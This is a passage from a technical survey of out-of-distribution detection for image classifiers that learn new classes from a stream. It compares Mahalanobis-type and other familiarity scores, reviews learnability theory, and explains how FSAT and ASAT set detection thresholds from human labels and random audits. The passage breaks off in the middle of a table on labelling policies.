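$$M_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k), \qquad s(z) = -\min_k M_k(z)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each feature varies within the classes and how the features vary together. All classes share one matrix because there are often too few examples of a single class to estimate a separate one. Strictly, $M_k$ is the squared distance. Kaymak and colleagues, whose system uses this family of scores, take the square root of $M_k$, which does not change the ranking of inputs.

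A deviation of three units gives a distance of 3/√4 = 1.5 along an axis with variance 4, and a distance of 3 along an axis with variance 1. A deviation therefore counts for less in directions where the class varies more. In the two-class example, the point (20,0) is at distance 16 from the nearest class, so any reasonable threshold flags it.

The score works less well for near unseen classes, which resemble the known ones, than for far ones, which differ from them in both meaning and style. For a network that knows the banded mongoose, the slender mongoose is a near case and a scan of a printed page is a far one. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced the problem to the way the distance adds up. In suitable coordinates it is a sum with one term per dimension:

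$$M(z) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Here $l_d$ is the deviation along direction $d$ and $\lambda_d$ is the variance in that direction. In an experiment with a network trained on CIFAR-100, images from CIFAR-10 served as the unseen inputs. They stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance but looked like known images in the remaining directions, which still added a large, uninformative amount to every score.

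A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. If the features of known inputs are normally distributed, the sum over $D$ dimensions has a mean of $D$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$. Suppose a similar species differs from a known one only in one direction, by four standard deviations. This adds 16 to its expected sum. With 10 dimensions, the standard deviation of the sum is about 4.5, so the difference is easy to see. With 2,048 dimensions, as in the Gorongosa network, the standard deviation is 64 and the AUROC is only about 0.57.

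The remedy that Ren and colleagues propose, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training data without regard to class:

$$R_k(z) = M_k(z) - M_0(z), \qquad s(z) = -\min_k R_k(z)$$

The two terms nearly cancel in directions where the known classes do not differ from one another. This raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811 in the CIFAR experiment, and from 0.831 to 1 in simulated data where only one direction separated known from unseen inputs.

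The subtraction also makes the score miss some unfamiliar inputs, as the two-class example shows. The combined data in that example have mean (2,0), with variance 5 along the first axis and 1 along the second.

| Point | Largest class probability | Distance to nearest class mean | Relative Mahalanobis distance (higher is less familiar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0), a class mean | 0.9997 | 0 | −0.8 |
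| (2,0), between the classes | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| (20,0), far along the first axis | 1.0000 | 16 | 191.2 |
| (4,16), far along the second axis | 0.9997 | 16 | −0.8 |

The point (4,16) gets the same relative distance as the class mean, because the two classes do not differ along the second axis. The relative distance is therefore better suited to unseen classes that differ from the known ones in the same ways as the known ones differ from each other. An input that differs in some other way may go undetected. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the relative distance becomes less effective with many features, because their correlations are hard to estimate. With 2,048 features, the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate.

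Taking square roots can change how the relative distance ranks inputs, though it doesn't affect the ranking by plain distance. Ren and colleagues subtract squared distances, which makes the score equivalent to a ratio of two probability densities. Kaymak and colleagues take the roots before subtracting, which can reverse the ranking of two inputs. An input with squared distances of 100 and 81 scores 19 without roots and 1 with them, while an input with squared distances of 25 and 9 scores 16 and 2. Two systems described as using the relative Mahalanobis distance may therefore flag different inputs.

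### Nearest examples and reconstruction

A class mean is a poor summary if the class consists of several separate groups, such as photographs of the same animal by day and by night. A nearest-neighbour score avoids means altogether. It compares the input with the stored features of the training examples and takes the distance to the $k$-th closest, $z_{(k)}$:

$$s(z) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

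With $k=1$, a single mislabelled or unusual training example can make its surroundings look familiar. A larger $k$ requires several examples nearby.

Feature reconstruction error is based on the idea that the features of one class vary in only a few directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of examples varies most. Rios, Ahuja and colleagues, in *incDFM*, fit one such analysis $\mathcal{T}_k$ to each class. The system compresses an input's features to those few directions, expands them again with the inverse $\mathcal{T}_k^{\dagger}$, and measures what was lost:

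$$\text{FRE}_k(z) = \lVert z - \mathcal{T}_k^{\dagger}(\mathcal{T}_k(z)) \rVert, \qquad s(z) = -\min_k \text{FRE}_k(z)$$

Suppose a class has three features, is centred on the origin and varies only in the first two. The point (3,4,2) is reconstructed as (3,4,0), with an error of 2. The point (100,100,0) is reconstructed exactly, with an error of 0, although it may be far from every example. The score measures how far an input lies outside the directions in which a class varies, but not how far it lies along them, so it can miss inputs that a Mahalanobis distance would catch.

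### Adding a class without the old data

| Score | What the system needs besides the classifier | Can it add a class without the old data? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, energy | Nothing | Usually not, because training the new output requires examples of the other classes |
| Mahalanobis distance | Class means and one shared covariance matrix | Yes, by adding a mean and keeping the matrix |
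| Relative Mahalanobis distance | The same, plus the mean and covariance of all the data together | Yes, if the overall mean and covariance can stay as they were |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | The features of every training example | Only if it has kept the old features |
| Feature reconstruction error | One PCA per class | Yes, by fitting a PCA to the new class |

For these reasons, Kaymak and colleagues reject softmax-type and nearest-neighbour scores for their stream. Softmax is not entirely ruled out, since activations like those in the two-class example can be computed directly from the class means. A system could add such an activation without old data, but its score would still increase with distance.

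Adding a class to the nearest-neighbour score requires no training, only more storage. For CIFAR-100, with 50,000 training images and 2,048 features per image, the score would need about 102 million stored numbers. The Mahalanobis distance would need about 4.4 million, and each new class would add only 2,048.

The scores also differ in how many examples they need before a new class starts to look familiar. A class mean can be computed from one example, though the estimate will be poor. With $k = 50$, a class with three stored examples barely affects the nearest-neighbour score, because the fiftieth neighbour almost always belongs to another class. A PCA with 20 directions needs at least 21 examples. Keeping the old covariance matrix avoids this wait, but requires assuming that the new class varies in the same way as the original ones.

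The stored means, matrices and features come from one version of the network, so they go out of date if further training changes the features it produces.

### Near and far unseen classes

The score that works best on far classes may not work best on near ones. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, Liu and colleagues used six collections of textures, scenes and house numbers as the unseen ones. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.841, energy 0.796 and softmax 0.755. When Ren and colleagues instead used the similar images of CIFAR-10 as unseen, softmax scored 0.801 and Mahalanobis 0.749. The relative distance scored 0.810, slightly better than softmax. The two teams used different networks and different versions of the Mahalanobis method, so the scores should be compared only within each test.

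Rios and colleagues suggest that one reason tests with far classes give good results is that images from different datasets often differ in low-level statistics, which a detector can use to separate them without picking up any difference in meaning. Photographs of a new species taken with the same camera lack these differences. Holding out classes from one dataset also removes them, but such tests are not always hard. When Hendrycks and Gimpel held out subjects from collections of text, softmax had an AUROC of 0.75 on newsgroup posts and 0.92 and 0.95 on two sets of news stories.

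Near classes remain difficult in recent tests, as the FPR95 of at least 51% on Fi-ImageNet-1k shows.

### Large pretrained networks

Networks pretrained on very large collections can provide better features for the same scores. In 2021, Ren and colleagues tested CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match images with captions, without training it further. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as unseen, the relative distance reached an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.897 for a network trained only on CIFAR-10. In the harder reverse test, the AUROC with CLIP was 0.818, only slightly above the 0.810 for a network trained from scratch.

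Fine-tuning on the known classes made a much larger difference. For a vision transformer, a type of network now common for images, it raised the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance in the harder test from 0.672 to 0.944. The AUROC of the relative distance rose from 0.799 to 0.931, so it no longer had an advantage. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't help separate classes, leaving little for the subtraction to correct. Part of the gain could also come from class information leaked by the pretraining labels.

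The relative distance did not improve results on every kind of data. On a test with DNA sequences from unseen bacteria, it raised a fine-tuned language model's score from 0.559 to 0.720. On requests to a digital assistant, the score was 0.979 with the plain distance and 0.976 with the relative one.

All of the 2025 experiments by Kaymak and colleagues use near classes from the same dataset. With the relative distance, the average F-score was 66.4 for the reduced ImageNet network, 70.6 for the older DINO network and 78.7 for DINOv2. For comparison, a system that flagged every input as unseen would score 66.7 if half of all inputs counted as unseen, and about 46 if each new class stopped counting as unseen after its 30th label. Better features help, but even with DINOv2 there are many errors on classes that resemble the known ones.

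### What theory rules out

Better features and formulas can only go so far, because the detector learns from known classes alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when such learning can succeed. They call a pairing of one distribution of known inputs with one distribution of unseen inputs a domain. An algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled known inputs and returns a detector. Detection is learnable over a set of domains if, for every domain $D$ in the set,

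$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h} R_D(h)\big] \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0$$

Here $R_D(h)$ is the expected error of detector $h$, and the infimum is the lowest error any detector in the permitted set can achieve. With enough data, the algorithm must come arbitrarily close to that error, whichever domain it faces.

If the set of domains includes every possible one, this is impossible for any useful set of detectors, because known and unseen inputs overlap in some domains. In the extreme case, the two distributions are identical. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is unseen, accepting everything has an error of $\alpha$ and rejecting everything has an error of $1-\alpha$. The best choice depends on whether $\alpha$ is above or below one half, which can't be learned from a sample of known inputs. Partial overlap causes the same problem. On a stream, the network itself can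 create overlap, as with the snowfield and the white house that share an average colour.

Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even when known and unseen inputs never overlap. Their result assumes that for every point, at least one permitted detector flags it, that detectors can accept infinitely many points, and that the set of detectors has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the detectors can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that learning is possible.

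*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the impossibility holds without any restriction on the detectors. In one of its constructions, the right detector accepts every point on a line segment except one, and the algorithm cannot tell which point is missing, however many known points it receives. The paper also proves that no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every domain where known and unseen inputs do not overlap, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of inputs that are unseen. If 1% of inputs are unseen, this bound is 0.99%. A system that never flags anything has an error of 1%, so in the worst case a detector does hardly any better.

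These are statements about the worst case, and Garov and Chaudhuri also identify assumptions under which learning is possible. Some of their guarantees are uniform, meaning the number of examples needed for a given accuracy has a limit known in advance. Others are non-uniform, meaning the algorithm eventually finds a good detector, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples that will take.

| Assumption about known and unseen inputs | Can a detector be learned? |
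|---|---|
| None | No |
| They do not overlap | Not in general |
| A gap wider than a known distance $\tau$ separates them | Yes; uniformly if the known region has a bounded size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one group changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes; uniformly if the known region has a bounded size |
| They do not overlap, and the known region is convex (without dents or holes) | Not in general, with two or more features |
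| The same, and the known inputs have a probability density | Yes, but not uniformly |

The algorithm for the case with a gap draws a ball of radius $\tau$ around every training example and accepts any input that falls inside one. No unseen input can lie that close to a known one, so there are no false acceptances, and false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the known region. This is the nearest-neighbour score with $k=1$ and a threshold of $-\tau$. But the number of balls needed can be enormous. A region ten balls wide takes roughly ten to cover in one dimension, 100 in two and $10^{20}$ in twenty.

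Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, reach a similar conclusion for far classes and show that nearest-neighbour detection works on them with enough data. They also prove impossibility results for the AUROC, so the difficulty does not come only from choosing a threshold. They find that a large enough network can learn detection if known and unseen classes do not overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet the second condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible CIFAR-sized images, a number with about 7,400 digits. Without further assumptions, any image absent from the training data could belong to an unseen class, so the guarantee has little practical value.

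Fang and colleagues describe a theory of near classes as an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri's result for smooth densities is a partial answer, since it does not require a gap. But the algorithm must be given the limits on smoothness in advance, just as it must be given $\tau$ when there is a gap, and examples of known classes do not show how close the unseen ones are. On a stream, the gap can also shrink as the system learns. Once the system has learned "leopard", a cheetah is closer to a known class than before, so a value of $\tau$ that was safe at deployment may no longer be safe.

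## Setting the threshold from human feedback

A threshold that accepts 95% of inputs from known classes can also accept most inputs from unseen classes. Vishwakarma and colleagues cite false acceptance rates of 60% to 96%, and *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) gives rates of 32% to 91% with CIFAR-10 as the known classes.

A simulation by Vishwakarma and colleagues shows why. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 and a mean of 5.5 for known inputs and −6 for unseen ones. A threshold of about −1.1 accepts 95% of known inputs and 11% of unseen ones. Halfway through one version of the simulation, the mean for unseen inputs rises to −5. The same threshold then accepts 16% of them, and nothing in the known data reveals the change. Accepting only 5% of unseen inputs would require a threshold of 0.6 before the change, which would accept 89% of known inputs, and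 1.6 after it, which would accept 84%.

To find that threshold, the system needs labelled unseen inputs, and it can only get them from the stream.

### The FSAT algorithm

Vishwakarma and colleagues designed an algorithm that adjusts the threshold as labels come in. The later paper calls it FSAT, for "fixed scoring, adaptive threshold", and it works with any familiarity score. The operator chooses a limit $\alpha$ on the false acceptance rate, such as 5%, and an audit probability $p$. The algorithm then works as follows:

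1. It starts with a threshold so high that it flags every input.
2. A person labels every flagged input. If the system accepts an input, it still sends it to the person with probability $p$.
3. For each candidate threshold, the system estimates the false acceptance rate from the scores of all inputs that the person has identified as unseen.
4. It adds a safety margin to each estimate.
5. It adopts the lowest candidate threshold whose estimate plus margin is at most $\alpha$. If there is none, it continues to flag everything.

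The lowest safe threshold raises the fewest false alarms, so the person has to review the fewest inputs from known classes.

The estimate has to allow for the fact that the person sees all the flagged inputs but only some of the accepted ones. It therefore uses weights:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{\sum_u w_u\,\mathbf 1[s_u \ge \tau]}{\sum_u w_u}$$

Both sums run over the inputs labelled as unseen, and $\mathbf 1[s_u \ge \tau]$ is 1 if threshold $\tau$ would have accepted input $u$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_u$ is 1 for an input that the system flagged and $1/p$ for one that it accepted and then audited. With $p = 0.2$, an audited input counts five times, because on average four similar inputs went unchecked. Yamada and colleagues use this form. Vishwakarma and colleagues instead divide by the number of unseen inputs, which is no longer known exactly once the system accepts some inputs without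 a check.

### Why accepted inputs need a random audit

Suppose the person has labelled 1,000 unseen inputs, and 50 of them score above the current threshold, so the estimated false acceptance rate is 5%. Another 1,000 unseen inputs arrive with the same scores. Without an audit, the person sees only the 950 that the system flags. The estimate falls to 50 out of 1,950, or 2.6%, although the true rate is still 5%. This lower estimate would allow the system to lower the threshold, and further labels would push the estimate down again. With an audit probability of $p = 0.2$, the person also sees about 10 of the 50 accepted inputs. Each counts five times, so the estimate is 100 out of 2,000, or 5%.

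The audit matters even more for a new class whose inputs all score above the threshold, because without it the person would never see an example. With $p = 0.2$, the first label comes after five such inputs on average, and the chance that 20 in a row go unlabelled is about 1%.

The audit has to be random. If the system checked only inputs just above the threshold, it would learn nothing about unseen inputs that score far above it. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), which bounds a deployed model's current error rate from a limited number of labels, describes uniform sampling as "the key condition" for its bound. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) lets the sampling probability differ between inputs, as long as the system knows each probability and none falls below a fixed minimum. The system weights each labelled input by one divided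 by its sampling probability, so it can check doubtful inputs more often and still have a valid estimate.

Rare audits can be enough while conditions are stable. Yamada and colleagues varied $p$ from 0.05 to 0.4 in a simulated stream of 100,000 inputs, of which 20% were unseen. The number of labels rose from about 36,000 to 60,000, while the final false acceptance rate stayed between 4.0% and 4.3%. However, with rare audits, it takes longer to find a new class that the system always accepts. At $p = 0.05$, it would take an average of 20 inputs from that class to get the first label.

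### The safety margin

The system recomputes the threshold after every label and always picks the lowest one that looks safe. An ordinary confidence interval allows for chance error in a single estimate made once, so it would eventually fail under such repeated use. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, note that with margins designed for a fixed sample size, the true error rate almost surely exceeds its limit infinitely often as the data accumulate.

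The margin in FSAT is valid at all times and for all candidate thresholds at once:

$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{3c}{N}\left[2\ln\ln\frac{3cN}{2} + \ln\frac{2L}{\delta}\right]}$$

Here $N$ is the number of labelled unseen inputs, $L$ the number of candidate thresholds and $\delta$ the failure probability the operator tolerates. The factor $c = 1 - b + b/p^2$ accounts for the extra noise from the audit, where $b$ is the share of labelled unseen inputs that comes from the audit. At a false acceptance rate of 5%, $c$ is about 1.25 for $p = 0.2$ and about 2.05 for $p = 0.05$.

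Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the actual false acceptance rate stays within the limit at all times after a start-up period. The proof assumes that the inputs are independent and that the distribution of unseen inputs doesn't change. The share of unseen inputs and the distribution of known ones don't affect which threshold is safe.

### What the guarantee costs in labels

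Before the system accepts anything, a person labels every input, so $c = 1$. The best possible estimate for any threshold is zero, so the system can't start accepting inputs until the margin alone is at most $\alpha$. With a 5% limit, a 5% failure probability and 1,000 candidate thresholds, this requires

$$N \ge \frac{3}{0.05^2}\left[2\ln\ln(1.5N) + \ln 40{,}000\right]$$

$N$ is on both sides, so we have to solve for it numerically, which gives about 18,300 labelled unseen inputs. If 20% of the stream is unseen, the person has to label about 91,500 inputs before the system can accept its first input.

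Yamada and colleagues' published margin is wider because it also covers changes to the familiarity score. It doubles the second logarithm and replaces $2L$ with $4UL$, where $U$ is the number of versions of the score. Even with $U = 1$, the requirement rises to about 32,800 labelled unseen inputs, or 164,000 requests.

Neither team used its published margin in its experiments. Vishwakarma and colleagues call the constants pessimistic and use a margin of the same general form with smaller ones:

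$$\tilde\psi = 0.5\sqrt{\frac{c}{N}\left[\ln\ln(0.75\,cN) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right]}$$

With $\delta = 20\%$, as in their experiments, this margin drops to 5% after about 332 labelled unseen inputs, or 1,660 requests. In their simulation, the first acceptance came after 1,770 inputs on average. Most of the saving comes from the smaller constants and from leaving the number of thresholds out of the margin. The higher failure probability explains little of it, since the published margin would still need about 16,600 labelled unseen inputs at $\delta = 20\%$.

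The constants were chosen by simulating 100 runs of 10,000 fair coin tosses and keeping the observed failure probability below 5%. This test does not replace the proof, because a coin has only one rate to estimate, while FSAT compares many thresholds. The system also started accepting inputs before the theorem would apply. At $\delta = 20\%$, the theorem applies only after the person has labelled about 640 unseen inputs.

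A stricter limit requires many more inputs before the first acceptance because the margin shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. In the simulation by Yamada and colleagues, which also used a tuned margin, the first acceptance came after about 2,500 inputs at a 5% limit and 66,000 at a 1% limit.

### Cheaper proofs

Much of FSAT's published labelling requirement comes from its method of proof. Its margin has to hold at all 1,000 candidate thresholds, but the false acceptance rate can only fall as the threshold rises. Hultberg and colleagues use this property in a more general setting. Applied to false acceptance, their argument starts from the lowest threshold that is truly safe. The system can choose an unsafe threshold only if its estimate of the false acceptance rate at this safe threshold is too low, so the margin needs to hold only there, at all times. With the same limit and failure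 probability as before, their formula allows the first acceptance after 138 labelled unseen inputs.

The method of Xu and colleagues treats the evidence for each threshold as the winnings of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the threshold is safe. In terms of false acceptance, the gambler's wealth is

$$W(\tau) = \prod_u \Big(1 + \lambda_u\big(\alpha - \mathbf 1[s_u \ge \tau]\big)\Big)$$

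where the product runs over the labelled unseen inputs and $\lambda_u$ is the size of each bet. The wealth grows a little whenever the threshold would have flagged an unseen input and shrinks a lot whenever it would have accepted one. If the false acceptance rate is at or above the limit, the wealth has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. The system can therefore use a threshold once its wealth, and that of every higher threshold, has reached 20.

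With the largest bet allowed, each correct flag multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95, so 59 in a row are enough. But a single false acceptance would reduce the wealth to zero, so a practical system would bet less and need more labels.

| Margin | Labelled unseen inputs before the first acceptance | Requests if 20% of inputs are unseen | Requests if 1% are unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSAT, published | 18,300 | 91,500 | 1,830,000 |
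| ASAT, published | 32,800 | 164,000 | 3,280,000 |
| FSAT, tuned, with $\delta = 20\%$ | 332 | 1,660 | 33,200 |
| Hultberg and colleagues | 138 | 690 | 13,800 |
| Xu and colleagues, largest bet | 59 | 295 | 5,900 |

No method can guarantee this limit with fewer than 59 labelled unseen inputs. A threshold with a false acceptance rate just above 5% still has a 5.1% chance of flagging 58 unseen inputs in a row, which is more than the permitted failure probability. The later Gorongosa batch had only 29 photographs of wild dogs and leopards, too few to guarantee a 5% limit even if experts had labelled every photograph in the batch.

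The figure of 138 assumes that the person labels every input, which is true only until the first acceptance. After that, the labels are selective, and the theorem of Hultberg and colleagues no longer applies directly. The weighted version of the betting method allows for selective labels. Neither team tested its method on detecting unseen classes with an audit, so these savings are so far only theoretical.

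### How FSAT performed

Vishwakarma and colleagues tested FSAT on simulated scores and on several real familiarity scores, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as known classes. They set $\alpha = 5\%$ and $p = 0.2$. The fixed threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs far exceeded the 5% limit in every test, and an adaptive threshold without a safety margin also exceeded it. With the tuned safety margin, FSAT stayed below the limit as long as the distribution of unseen inputs did not change.

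After the first acceptance, the threshold was still higher than necessary and fell slowly. In the simulation with 20% unseen inputs, the false acceptance rate took about 9,000 inputs to come within two percentage points of the limit and about 40,000 to come within one. The second figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 38,000 over ten runs. When only 2.5% of the inputs were unseen, the first acceptance alone took about 14,200 inputs.

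### When the unseen inputs change

New kinds of unseen input can make an old threshold unsafe, and a long history of labels then slows the correction. If 10,000 labelled unseen inputs come from before the change and 1,000 from after it, the older ones dominate the estimate. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore also tested a version that uses only the most recent labelled unseen inputs. It reports a change when the estimated false acceptance rate minus the margin exceeds the limit. A cautious operator can then have the system discard its stored labels and return to flagging everything.

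A small window detects changes sooner, but its margin can never become very narrow. Among the window sizes tested with restarts, 10,000 was a reasonable compromise, while 5,000 detected the change earlier but left the threshold too conservative. These results depend on the tuned margin. The published margin, with 1,000 candidate thresholds and a 5% failure probability, is still 6.7% at 10,000 labelled unseen inputs, so the system would never accept anything if the limit were 5%.

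*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses betting for the opposite purpose, to detect when a threshold has stopped being safe. Each candidate threshold has its own gambler, who bets that the threshold's error rate has exceeded the limit. Once the gambler's wealth reaches $1/\delta$, the system marks the threshold as unreliable. The method makes no assumption about how the data change, and the probability of wrongly rejecting a given safe threshold is at most $\delta$. However, it needs the true label of every input. It also doesn't determine which of the remaining thresholds to use, because the guarantee covers each threshold separately and not a choice among them.

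Another approach gives up the guarantee at each moment and controls only the long-run average. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, moves a threshold a little after each outcome. Applied to labelled unseen inputs, the rule is

$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 after a false acceptance and 0 after a correct flag, and $\eta$ is the step size. With a 5% limit, a false acceptance raises the threshold by $0.95\eta$ and a correct flag lowers it by $0.05\eta$. The two balance when one unseen input in 20 gets through. With bounded scores, the average approaches the target however the inputs change, but the rate can be far too high for a while.

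This rule requires a record of every false acceptance, which a detector lacks. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) proves that a version of it works when an agent sees the outcomes only of the options it selected. But a detector that sends flagged inputs to a person gets labels only for those inputs, and false acceptances occur among the inputs it didn't flag, so an operator would still need the random audit to use such a rule.

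*Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) extends adaptive conformal inference to decisions about selected inputs only. Its method, OnlineSCI, bounds the share of errors among those inputs for any sequence of data. In one demonstration with CIFAR-10 images, cars and trucks were the known classes and cats were new. OnlineSCI flagged eight of 20 images as new, one of them wrongly, while three earlier methods flagged none.

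For a detector, this bounds the share of flags that are wrong, and so the labeller's wasted work. It doesn't bound the false acceptance rate. Applying the bound to accepted inputs instead would limit the share of accepted inputs that are unseen, which is still not the false acceptance rate. If only 1% of the stream is unseen, a system that accepts everything already meets a 5% limit on that share. OnlineSCI also requires the true label after every decision, whether or not the system flagged the input.

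### Relearning the score with ASAT

FSAT can only move the threshold along a fixed score. If the score separates known and unseen inputs badly, a safe threshold will flag many known inputs, and more labels won't change that. ASAT ("adaptive scoring, adaptive threshold"), by Yamada and colleagues, also uses the labels to train a new score. Let $A(g,\tau)$ be the share of known inputs that score $g$ and threshold $\tau$ accept, and $F(g,\tau)$ the false acceptance rate. The objective is

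$$\max_{g,\,\tau}\; A(g,\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(g,\tau) \le \alpha$$

An optimiser cannot easily work with this directly, because an input is either accepted or not, and small changes to the score usually have no effect on the counts. ASAT therefore replaces each yes-or-no decision with a smooth function that rises steeply from 0 to 1 at the threshold. It also replaces the strict limit with a penalty:

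$$\min_{g,\,\tau}\; -\tilde A(g,\tau) + 1.5\,\tilde F(g,\tau)$$

A small two-layer network computes the new score from the classifier's existing features, so the classifier doesn't change. Training the network requires stored data from the known classes as well as the labelled unseen inputs, whereas FSAT doesn't need such data.

In the tests without a shift, the system trained a new score after every 100 newly labelled unseen inputs at first, then every 500, and later every 1,000. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the false acceptance rate stays below the limit, so ASAT discards the threshold from this optimisation and computes a new one with the FSAT procedure. It adopts the new score only if the share of known inputs accepted rises by more than an allowance for chance. With 10,000 stored known inputs and a 5% failure probability, that allowance is 3.8 percentage points.

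Yamada and colleagues tested ASAT with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, $p = 0.2$ and 20% unseen inputs, repeating each run five times. In the tests without a shift, the unseen images came from CIFAR-100 alone or from a mixture of CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and the scene collection Places365. Both FSAT and ASAT kept the false acceptance rate below 5%. ASAT took longer to start accepting inputs because its tuned margin was 30% wider, so it needed about 1.7 times as many labelled unseen inputs to reach the same margin. It later overtook FSAT in every test. When both started from the energy score, ASAT improved the share of accepted known inputs by over 40% towards the end of the stream.

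The comparison with an ordinary classifier shows that the separate threshold step matters. The team trained a network of the same size to distinguish known from unseen inputs, using the labels collected up to each point. It learned to separate them, but its false acceptance rate exceeded the 5% limit because nothing in its training enforced that limit.

In further tests, the type of unseen input changed at step 50,000. Switching from digits, house numbers and textures to images more like CIFAR-10 temporarily raised the false acceptance rate above the limit. The reverse switch caused no violation. After a switch from Places365 to CIFAR-100, ASAT at first exceeded the limit by more than FSAT did, because ASAT's score had specialised in recognising the earlier unseen images. ASAT then brought the rate back below 5% and again accepted more known inputs than FSAT. Smaller windows shortened the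 violation but lowered the share of known inputs that ASAT eventually accepted.

### The proof and the experiments differ

The guarantee for ASAT covers a variant that Yamada and colleagues did not run. In their experiments, the system set the threshold for each new score using all the labelled unseen inputs, including those it had just used to train that score. Training lowers the scores of these inputs, so the estimated false acceptance rate may be lower than the rate on new inputs. The system also deployed each new score immediately and used the tuned margin.

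The variant in the proof sets the threshold using only inputs that arrive after the new score is trained. The old score stays in use until the new one has enough labels. This removes the bias but requires a very large number of labels. With the published margin, 1,000 candidate thresholds and a 5% failure probability, the first version of the score would need about 32,800 new labelled unseen inputs, but a stream of 100,000 inputs with 20% unseen contains only about 20,000. The evidence that ASAT respects the limit is therefore experimental, and the paper leaves open why reusing the training examples works so well.

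FSAT and ASAT assume that the person's labels are correct. This assumption matters most when unseen inputs are rare, because a few known inputs mislabelled as unseen could then outnumber the truly unseen ones.

A system can also use labels to improve the score, though this guarantees nothing about the threshold. In *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026), physicians label at most 5% of medical images, chosen from those that score just above an estimated boundary between known and unseen. The system then lowers the scores of images that resemble confirmed unseen ones and raises the scores of images that resemble confirmed known ones. This reduced the average FPR95 on four collections from 72.6% to 60.3%. With randomly chosen images, FPR95 was 62.5%, so most of the gain came from using the labels and not from how the images were chosen. Random selection was therefore only slightly worse in these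 tests, and with known sampling probabilities it would also allow an estimate of the false acceptance rate.

### Limits of an average rate

FSAT and ASAT limit the false acceptance rate over all unseen inputs together, which allows much higher rates for individual classes. If one species makes up 4% of unseen inputs, the system could accept every photograph of it and still meet a 5% limit, provided it accepted few other unseen inputs. The species would then reach a labeller only through the random audit.

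The average also changes when the system learns a class. Neither method learns classes, since both use a label only to decide whether an input was known or unseen. Suppose 800 of 1,000 unseen inputs are wild dogs, of which the system accepts 1%, and the other 200 belong to rarer species, of which it accepts 20%. It then accepts 48 of the 1,000, or 4.8%, which is within the limit. Once "wild dog" becomes a known class, only the rarer species are still unseen. The false acceptance rate at the same threshold is then at least 20%, because adding a class can only raise a score based on the nearest known class. The system would have to set a new threshold from the 200 labelled examples of those species, far fewer than the 18,300 that FSAT's published margin requires.

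## Which inputs are sent for labelling, and who labels them

FSAT sends every flagged input and a random sample of the accepted ones to a person for labelling. When unseen classes are rare, this can produce more requests than anyone has time to answer. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs with 1% unseen, the detector flagged 590 inputs, of which only 95 were from unseen classes. An operator who can get only 50 labels has to choose which inputs to send.

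### Four policies

Active learning is the study of how to train a good model with few labels by choosing which inputs to label. A system that has to add new classes can follow one of four basic policies, or a mix of them.

Kaymak and colleagues request a label for every input the detector flags, so every new-class input it catches gets labelled, but labellers also spend time on false alarms. A second policy is to request labels only for the most unfamiliar inputs, because these are the most likely to belong to a new class. A third is to request labels for ambiguous inputs, whose scores are close to the threshold, because the detector is most likely to be wrong about these.

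The fourth policy is to request labels for a random sample of the whole stream. Vishwakarma and colleagues included a random audit in FSAT because the other three policies can't measure how many unseen inputs the system accepts. But collecting unseen examples this way takes many more requests. If 1% of inputs are unseen, finding 30 of them takes about 3,000 random requests, compared with about 190 requests for flagged inputs in the example above.

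### The most unfamiliar inputs

Sasli and Coughlin (2026), in *Anomaly-ranked confirmation slows new-class learning*, tested whether the most unfamiliar inputs are also good training examples. They used CIFAR-100 and Gravity Spy, a collection of 22 types of noise from the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors. In each run, they left two classes out of training, one of which was the target, and mixed examples of both with some from the known classes. The system could request a fixed number of labels. Of the labelled examples, only those of the target class went into retraining. Recognition is the share of held-out target-class examples that the retrained classifier identified, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

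| How the system chose 20 requests | Gravity Spy: examples found | Gravity Spy: recognition | CIFAR-100: examples found | CIFAR-100: recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most unfamiliar inputs | 15.6 | 57% | 10.8 | 70% |
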